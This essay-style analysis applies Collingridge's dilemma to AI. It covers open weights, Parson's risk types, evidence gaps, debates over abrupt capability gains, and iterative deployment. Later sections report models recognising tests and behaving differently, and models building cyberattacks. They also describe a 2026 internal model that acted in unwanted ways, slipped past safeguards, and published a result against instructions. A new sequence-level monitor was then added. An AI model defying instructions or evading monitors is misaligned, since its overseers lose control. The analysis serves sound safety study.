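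Whether the bank can reverse its decision depends mostly on what it did beforehand. If it already has a second way of identifying callers, it can switch off the voice check in an afternoon; otherwise, it has to close the phone line as well. A jump therefore breaks Collingridge's condition for some organizations but not for others. Jumps do the most damage where losses grow faster than the organization can respond, or where nobody can undo them.

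This also shows that Collingridge's method can replace only part of forecasting. As Genus and Stirling stress, he judged a technology by qualities that people can observe now, such as its flexibility, rather than by predicted outcomes. A bank can observe its own lead times, contracts and alternatives, but not whether thefts will double every week, because that depends on tools and criminals it hasn't encountered. To decide how much error it could survive, the bank needs at least a scenario of how bad the error might be, though it still doesn't need to predict when it would happen.

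Collingridge's approach can also slow an organization down. By 1992 he was arguing that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. That could improve a reactor program that takes ten years. But if the fraud, legal and customer service departments can all veto changes to the voice check, approval could easily take four weeks instead of the one the bank allowed. The bank could authorize the fraud team in advance to suspend the check on its own, and keep the vetoes for choosing a permanent replacement.

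### Openly released weights

Openly released AI models are a harder case. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training and uses to turn an input into an output. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can take such a release back. Other copies remain even if a website deletes its own. Users can also train the safeguards out of the model, and the developer can't make anyone install a correction. A developer that keeps the weights and runs the model itself can usually correct it for every user at once.

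Publishing the weights of a dangerous model plainly fails Collingridge's condition, but open release does well on several of his other criteria. A bank that can run an open model on its own computers has more options, depends less on one supplier, and can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes. Outside researchers can examine the model and challenge the developer's claims about it, which counters dogmatism. The same release can lower the bank's control cost while leaving the developer no way to correct a mistake, so whether a decision is corrigible depends on who would have to correct it.

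Supporters of open release can fairly reply that nobody needs to recall a harmless model. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. But it is hard to know before release whether a model will stay harmless, since users may later improve it with tools or further training. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested versions trained to be harmful and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such testing is sensible because release is irreversible, but it can't cover methods that people invent afterwards.

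A developer can also divide the decision into stages. It can offer the model to a small group, then to everyone through its own computers, and publish the weights last. This gives the developer evidence while it can still stop, but the final stage is as irreversible as before. (A later section asks how much a developer learns from one release that helps with the next.)

Small steps can also mislead people. Developers sometimes judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small additions can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by about 63%, although no developer took a large step. Moving in small steps protects people when they can go back, or at least stop. Ten small steps that nobody can reverse may be as bad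 as one large step and harder to notice.

### Parson's revision

The legal scholar Edward Parson thinks the starkest form of Collingridge's dilemma is too gloomy. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), he observes that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks quite well over the past four decades. Collingridge assumed that as a technology ages, knowledge of it rises and control over it falls. Parson treats knowledge and control as separate from age, so strong control can make up for weak knowledge, and a new technology may do harm in ways that people already understand. He describes three types of risk that societies have managed well and three that they have managed badly. The last column below applies these types to AI, but only its final entry comes from Parson.

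| Type of risk | Record | Knowledge | Control | Parson's example | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Good | Strong | Slow but catches up | Air pollutants from combustion | Wrong refund answers |
| Precaution built into the whole system | Good | Weak | Strong | Nuclear power, airliners | Models run by a few large developers |
| Danger from research itself | Good, or lucky | Very weak | Very strong | Experiments on lethal flu viruses | A stronger model still in the laboratory |
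| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Bad | Weak at first | Contested | Smog from car exhaust | Models that behave differently when tested |
| Danger depends on how people react | Bad | Weak | Spread over many users | Smartphones and driving | Cloned-voice fraud |
| Many technologies under one vague name | Bad | Weak | Easy to misdirect | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology | AI as a whole |

The first type shows why a new technology need not bring an unknown risk. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," Parson writes. A regulator who knows what a pollutant does to lungs can act on a new engine that emits it. Regulation still tends to arrive late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road. Parson counts this as success only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly while the rules catch up, and a capability jump can take away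 the time they need to do so.

Parson's boldest example is nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the technology that suffered most from the dilemma. Parson reports no projected radiation deaths from Three Mile Island and almost none from Fukushima, where the evacuation killed about 50 people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and he cites a projection of some 4,000 later cancer deaths. By comparison, coal-fired power stations in the United States were causing an estimated 13,200 deaths a year in 2010. These figures are evidence against the claim that nobody can run reactors safely, but they have no bearing on Collingridge's complaint that large reactors are slow to build and expensive to abandon. Parson also concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

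An organization that declines to forecast can learn from the nuclear and aviation industries. Their engineers added several layers of protection without knowing which failure would come first. A small number of competent organizations ran the equipment and learned from minor faults, and almost everyone agreed on the need to prevent a disaster.

It is debatable whether advanced AI belongs with them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few companies can make one, which could make AI easier to control. But Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers can't yet give the quantitative assurances of reliability that older safety-critical industries often have to give. AI companies also compete to release first, and people disagree about how serious the danger is. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the risk is no longer confined to a few facilities. The comparison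 with laboratory research has a similar weakness. The US government could pause the flu experiments by withholding public funds, but private companies pay for much of the most advanced AI work.

Parson puts AI as a whole among the vaguely defined technologies, where he expects the most trouble. He also warns that a single name can hide important differences between risks, which is a good reason to classify AI harms one at a time. Even then, people can disagree about where a harm belongs. A bank's fraud manager may see calls that use cloned voices as ordinary impersonation, a familiar harm that better identity checks will bring under control. Her colleague may think the danger lies in how quickly thousands of amateurs take up a cheap tool, and so classify the same calls as a risk that depends on people's reactions. The manager would probably improve the bank's existing controls, while her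 colleague would worry that they will be too slow.

For the harder types, Parson recommends acting earlier and making controls easy to tighten, loosen or redirect. He would also let risk assessors speculate in a disciplined way about how people might want to use a capability. His example is the gene-editing kit, which already sold for about $200 when he was writing. Once thousands of hobbyists own one, he sees little choice but to hope for the best if no one intervened earlier. He admits that his plan would move some authority from elected bodies to technical experts. Collingridge would probably have disliked that, because he thought experts already served large organizations too readily.

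### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but it puts more weight on the danger that a bad safeguard will become entrenched. Some governments, for example, decide which models need extra precautions by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold may miss. By then companies may have built their compliance work around the old rule, and changing it will cost them money. Parson's advice to keep controls adjustable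 applies here too.

Waiting may also bring less knowledge than Collingridge expected. In his account, people eventually learn what a technology does. With AI, a government may finish studying a model after its developer has replaced it. Major laws usually take years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. More testing doesn't always help, because models have become more likely to recognize a test and behave differently in it.

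Some of the evidence policymakers lack already exists. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma partly to gaps in scientific understanding and partly to information that developers have but don't share, such as what data they used and which safety problems they found. Weak commercial incentives and slow institutions worsen it. Early effort can't reveal how people will use a technology that hardly anyone has yet, but a government can require a company to disclose the results of a test it has already run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that policymakers could help greatly by setting up systems for developers to report such evidence.

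Earlier reports would greatly reduce the invented bank's losses. If a developer had to warn banks of a new voice-cloning ability four weeks before releasing it, and the bank started work at once, fraudsters would have five weeks to exploit the phone line instead of nine. With thefts doubling weekly, the loss would fall from $10.2 million to $620,000. The bank would get no such warning if the new tool came from someone who had modified an open model at home.

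## How abrupt have AI capability gains been?

Four weeks' warning helps the bank much more if new capabilities arrive suddenly than if they creep up over years. People who call AI progress abrupt may mean any of three things:

- The trend has broken. AI systems improve faster than they used to, so a growth rate measured two years ago is now too low.
- The trend is smooth but steep. Anyone could have extended the line, but many organizations could not have kept up with it.
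- The average is smooth, but particular abilities appear suddenly. A bank could know roughly how capable next year's models will be and still not know whether they will hold a phone conversation in a customer's voice.

There is decent evidence for each of them, and they call for different preparations.

### The emergence dispute

The claim about particular abilities is the oldest of the three. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model's average error falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, while specific skills appear without warning. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Later that year, Jason Wei and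 colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results.

In response, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In a large collection of tests, most of the apparent jumps occurred on measures that gave no credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored arithmetic by how close the answer was, the same models improved gradually.

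Suppose an AI agent has to complete ten steps in a row to defraud a bank customer. Each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failure ruins the attempt.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole fraud |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column climbs steadily. Someone who saw only the right column would think that nothing was happening until about 80% and that the ability then appeared suddenly.

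Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the measurement, but all-or-nothing scoring is often the correct way to count harm, since the customer loses money only when all ten steps succeed. Their result is more useful for early warning. At a 70% success rate per step, the fraud almost never works and the bank's incident log stays empty, yet a tester who counted completed steps would already see that the model was getting close. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does something like this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and records the average number of steps each model completes. In results that accompany AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

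Even a perfectly smooth trend in average error doesn't help anyone decide which attack to simulate. When OpenAI published its models' average error in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### The break in 2024

The best evidence for a break in the trend concerns 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight growth curves on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted later models, mainly over the following six months. On three of the measures, a single straight line did badly and two separate lines worked best,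 with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards.

Epoch found no acceleration on the remaining measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at each task and no outside tools. The three measures that did show acceleration lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones (reinforcement learning). A bank chatbot's judgment about an upset customer may not have improved at the same rate. The WeirdML data begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch could have missed a modest break in the trend.

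The break looks less like a single event when the companies are considered separately. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist writes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured Anthropic's speedup at 1.9-fold and thought AI's help with research had probably caused much of it, though METR had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late to adopt a training method OpenAI was already using.

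AI may keep speeding up its own development if METR is right, but if nostalgebraist is right, each company gets the boost only once. In that case, a bank that rents AI from a company that hasn't had the boost yet should expect a break in that company's capability trend, even though the industry average no longer shows one.

### Two measures of 2026

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so at that rate the best score would be about 168 a year later. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and the extra six points equal about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the model as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.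 But Epoch's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 152 to 158. If its true score was 158, the year's gain was 16 points, close to the usual 14.

The other measure, pretraining loss, shows a far more abrupt change. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, teaches the model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use it as a shared safety measure. In METR's analysis of 13 of those models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

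There are reasons to doubt that this means AI progress became seven times faster. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it alone can't explain a bend two years later.

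The more interesting objection is that the bend is real but reflects delayed progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the steep line should flatten once the backlog clears. That is plausible, and it fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. It would still be a poor excuse for an organization that was unprepared, because the organization would have only six months to respond to two years of progress.

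Loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone who tracked only loss would have missed this gain, which equals more than eighteen months of the index's usual progress.

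In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction, as loss broke its trend but the broad indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR staff offered a hypothesis for this gap on December 5, which is that models may differ in how well they use a long written answer. So far, the evidence is strong for a break in 2024 and for a break in one company's pretraining in 2026, but weak for a second break in overall capability.

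### How large is a large gain?

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, seems to provide the clearest example of a jump. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate good models from better ones.

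Percentages exaggerate the abruptness. Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve, because a model that improves steadily passes few problems at first, then many of middling difficulty, then the last hard ones. Suppose ability rose at a constant rate over those fourteen months, on the standard logistic curve that Epoch uses for its index. The score would have gone from 5% to 22%, 59%, 88% and 98% at equal intervals. The second interval alone brings 37 points, although nothing sped up. (Epoch revised the problems in between, so this is only an illustration.)

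Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. The Epoch index gets its even steps by assuming a shape for the S-curve that relates a model's ability to its benchmark scores. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It rises exponentially, while the Epoch index rises in a nearly straight line. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical scales. If each hour of time horizon counted as an equal unit of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.

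Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports part of this with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Lewis's argument about the size of capability gains is persuasive, and it undercuts confident claims that progress is exponential as much as claims that it has stalled. But he allows that the measures mostly rank models correctly, and an organization often needs only that ranking. The bank wants to know whether any available tool can now get past its telephone check, and it can test that without measuring how much more capable this year's tool is than last year's.

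### A smooth trend seen at intervals

A steady trend can outpace a slow observer, as the earlier example of a bank and a regulator showed. AISI publishes the fastest well-documented rate of improvement in cyber capabilities. It gives models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a security weakness. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgment for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, using at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

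The doubling applies only to the length of the tasks in this setting and does not measure the number of attacks or the damage they do. AISI says the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and the simulated networks used elsewhere in its tests had no active defenders.

The table shows how much task length grows between one check and the next. It includes AISI's own slower estimate from November 2025 and an estimate by the research firm Lyptus, based on a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers the Lyptus estimate.

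| Estimate | Doubling time | Quarterly review | Annual review | Three-year lawmaking process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.4 times | 4.3 times | 80 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 5.9 times | 200 times |

At the fastest rate, the length of tasks a model can do would grow from 16 minutes to 25 minutes by a quarterly review and to an hour and a half by an annual one. After a legislature had spent three years on a law, the model could do tasks of about 54 hours, longer than a human expert's working week.

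The three-year column is much less certain than the others because small differences in the doubling time compound. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would mean three-year growth of about 150 to 440 times. AISI also warns that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (a later section covers its effect on banks and regulators), scored well above the curve. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because the models succeeded at nearly all its longest tasks. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and none over twelve.

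ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a similar pattern in METR's data on software tasks. Allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the horizon lengths, which helps anyone using that rate to choose a review interval.

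The review interval is also only part of the response time. If a new capability appears the day after the invented bank's quarterly review, thirteen weeks pass before anyone looks. In the refund case, measuring the problem, fixing it and getting approval took another six. Over those nineteen weeks, task length grows 1.9 times at AISI's faster rate, so a safeguard built to withstand a doubling barely holds. With an annual review, the growth would far exceed what the safeguard was built for. The bank can work this out from past measurements and its own records, if it assumes that the recent rate will continue for another few months. That assumption is a modest forecast, and the models above AISI's trend show how even a modest forecast can be wrong.

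### Who forecast wrongly, and in which direction

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that they mostly underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

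| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
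| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers gave the last of these answers in December 2024 and were wrong by 28 years. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

These misses are less independent than they look. Most of the forecasters were guessing whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, and when it did, their forecasts were all too slow. If progress had been slower over those 18 months, they could all have been too fast. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, including his own. He does report errors in the other direction, such as his estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

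*AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress described earlier, also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, put actual progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. That was still closer than most of the cautious forecasts. An organization that dismissed the scenario as hype and planned for little change would have been further off.

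Todd traces his errors to two habits. He forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the new one, and he treated each percentage point on a test as equal progress, when going from 2% to 4% can take as much as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both habits. This is some evidence that people can learn to forecast AI over a year or so.

It is less useful to anyone who needs a date for one particular ability. The mathematics forecast missed by decades, even though the forecasters worked in the field. A risk committee has good reason to distrust such dates, but the recent record suggests it should worry more about them being too late than too early.

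### From capability to impact

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists whom Lazar cites on slow adoption, would predict. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a method from the products built on it, and both of these from diffusion, the slow process by which people and organizations change how they work to make use of them. Electric motors took decades to transform factories, because owners gained little until they had redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further. A jump in capability therefore need not be a jump in impact. (They also build a case for resilience on this, which a later section takes up.)

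Lazar's reply, that an update can reach existing users quickly, fits the launch of GPT-6 Astra. On launch day, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organizations and planned to offer it to every paying ChatGPT user within days. Electric motors did not reach factory owners this way. Some friction remains, because 李 reports that developers pay 2.5 times as much for the new model as for the previous one, and having access to a model is different from reorganizing a business around it. By Todd's figures, people had AI help with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, although that was more than most forecasters had expected. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has since more than doubled.

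Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about harms that depend on institutions changing, such as mass unemployment. A model update matters much more where people have already handed a task to the software. If a bank's chatbot can change account details and its supplier replaces the underlying model overnight, the new model's abilities and faults reach every customer by morning without anyone at the bank deciding to adopt it.

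Slow diffusion can work in attackers' favor. Epoch gave an openly released model, GLM 5.3, the published fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser before they had reached users. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the model worked backwards from the fixes to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Although the defenders had already fixed the flaws, they were exposed because an attacker could use the new capability at once, while the fixes still had to reach more than 200 million people.

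## Does learning from one AI release prepare a developer for the next?

Firefox users stayed exposed until the fixes reached them. An AI developer is better placed because it can change a model before anyone outside the company has it. But it has to know what might go wrong, and much of that knowledge comes from models it has already released. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems in steps so that experience with each informs the safeguards of the next. This can prepare OpenAI for a capability jump only if the lessons from one model still hold for a much more capable one.

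### OpenAI's two worlds

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI argues that if progress were discontinuous in this way, a developer could learn little from existing systems about the one that matters, and could only rehearse by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects progress to be continuous, with the first AGI being one of a series of steadily more useful systems. A developer can then learn how to make the next system safe by watching what happens with the current one.

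Suppose a bank's chatbot can only answer questions. Fraudsters will still try to trick it, and the developer can use their tricks to test a later model that can move money. This works if fraudsters try similar tricks on the later model. It works less well if the later model can fail in ways the chatbot couldn't, for instance by making a long series of transfers that each look normal.

OpenAI qualifies its own policy by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and saying that the best time to act is before a risk fully materializes. If a future model is too dangerous for general release, the company may offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

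### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind relies on a similar assumption, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define more carefully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and call "approximate continuity". They assume that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If progress is roughly continuous, they can plan just a few steps ahead, test their methods on the models they have, and correct mistakes along the way. If one step could lead from a chatbot to a system that makes all human work obsolete, they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem.

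The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress can be. Suppose each doubling of a developer's inputs raises its model's success rate on some dangerous task by five points, and the developer needs three months to build and test a safeguard. If inputs double every year, the success rate rises by just over one point during those three months. If AI systems take over the research and inputs double every month, it rises by 15 points. Progress is equally continuous in both cases, but a developer whose existing safeguards aren't adequate for a 15-point increase would face a capability jump.

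Shah and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration plausible, but they argue that AI would speed up safety work too, so the amount of work done to prepare for each gain might stay about the same. That could be true of writing and running tests, but it is less likely for a bank's approval process or a regulator's consultation, which can move only as fast as the people involved. Relying on AI to speed up safety work also means trusting AI systems to help make their successors safe.

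They can tolerate some surprises, under three conditions:

- No jump is too large. A model should not go in one step from failing at a task to doing it reliably, because the worst harms depend on complex plans that need reliable performance.
- Jumps are rare. A developer can sometimes respond to a surprise with a crash program, but this is too expensive to do routinely.
- Jumps are narrow. If a model leaps ahead in one skill only, its other weaknesses will probably keep it from doing much harm.

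The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. Shah and colleagues searched the research on sudden abilities and found only a few tasks on which models went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step of scale. Their evidence on broad measures is more mixed. One study they cite predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. A developer that expected a score of 40% and got 60% might find its safeguards badly out of date. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which raised several broad measures at once, is at least some evidence against the third condition.

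Shah and colleagues say that continuity only justifies extrapolating from trends when deciding what to prepare for, so developers still need foresight. They also think developers must start working on severe harms before seeing them. Their approach assumes that the next model will resemble an extrapolation of the current one, so a company that refuses to forecast at all can't adopt it. Releases help with that extrapolation because users often discover abilities that the developer overlooked.

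### Continuous does not mean slow

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* accuses OpenAI of doublespeak about the pace of AI progress. It gives the views of one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, and not those of the institute. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, however steep, so continuous progress can be predictable without being safe. OpenAI uses "continuous" to suggest that the transition will be manageable, yet it also expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s.

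The MIRI researcher also objects to OpenAI's principle of "embracing uncertainty", meaning learning from deployment rather than from theory alone, because scientists have no duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. The researcher compares OpenAI's language with a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, which both used gaps in the science as a reason to carry on. The comparison is a little unfair, because those advertisements played down the harm, while OpenAI admits that AI could cause an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But the researcher is right that a company can't decide whether to proceed from uncertainty alone. Collingridge's condition is a better rule, and a wrong refund answer meets it far more easily than a loss of control over AI does.

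On the burden of proof, the researcher points out that OpenAI has no solution to the alignment problem and hopes more capable AI will help find one. In 2023, OpenAI said the techniques it then used would not scale to superintelligence because they relied on human supervision, and people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. This is a specific reason to expect that lessons from one model will at some point stop applying to later ones, and OpenAI's newer page does not discuss it.

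The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment at current capability levels, with proper precautions. His objection, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, concerns phase changes, the points between one model and the next where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks new capabilities will often both cause these failures and make them more dangerous. A company that responds only to the effects it can already see will respond too late to anything that grows exponentially. He concludes that iterative deployment works well only if the company also considers at each step whether to stop.

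OpenAI says people saw the launch of ChatGPT as either a setback or a learning opportunity, depending on whether they expected sudden progress. Mowshowitz thinks the launch's main effect was instead to set off a rush of spending and competition. If he is right, a release can teach a developer about one model but also leave it less time to use the lesson.

### The GPT-2 precedent

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and released a smaller one. It feared that people would use such models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company now describes that decision as "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden breakthrough.

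Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts welcomed it given what people knew at the time. Mowshowitz similarly argues that critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately, when nobody understood what the effects might be. In his view, the staged release let the company learn about those effects while it could still halt the release.

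Brundage has the better argument. A bank that tries a new payment system on 1% of its customers and finds no faults wasn't foolish to run the trial, because it didn't know the result beforehand. OpenAI learned from GPT-2 that one model did little harm. That is almost no evidence about whether staged release is worth the delay, which depends on how much harm there would have been if the fears had been correct.

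### A long-running model in 2026

A better test of the policy came in 2026, which OpenAI describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company was using a general-purpose model internally, with limited access and monitoring. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It began to behave in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access.

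OpenAI then turned the failures into new test cases. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. Many of the old safeguards checked one action at a time, so OpenAI added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence, in effect assessing where it is heading, and can pause the work until a user has looked at it. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

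OpenAI checked the changes by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The replay resembles the invented bank rerunning its 60 wrong refund answers after the fix. These results are reasonable evidence about known failures, though the model doesn't always repeat a failure on replay, and several weeks is a short time.

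OpenAI presents the case as support for iterative deployment. Limited use revealed a problem that the company's tests and advance theorizing had missed, and the company had new safeguards in place before it widened access.

A critic can cite the same events to argue that experience with earlier models gave OpenAI a false picture of how strong its defenses were. Those models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, so their good record was weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold against a model that kept trying. The tests failed just when a new ability made failure more serious, which is what Mowshowitz means by a phase change.

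Both readings are fair. Lessons from earlier models did not prepare OpenAI for the new kinds of failure, but it was able to notice them and stop because of decisions about access, which required no prediction of what would go wrong. The model had few users, all inside the company, someone was watching it, and nobody's business depended on keeping it running. If OpenAI had given the same model to every paying customer, it would probably have discovered the same faults, but only after they had done much more harm. It could not have paused the model at all if it had published the weights.

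Even so, the limited trial was not fully reversible. The model once published a result outside the company, against its instructions. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work. Releasing a research result did no great damage, but a company that relies on pausing a model also has to consider what the model can send out before anyone pauses it.

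### Do fixes carry over?

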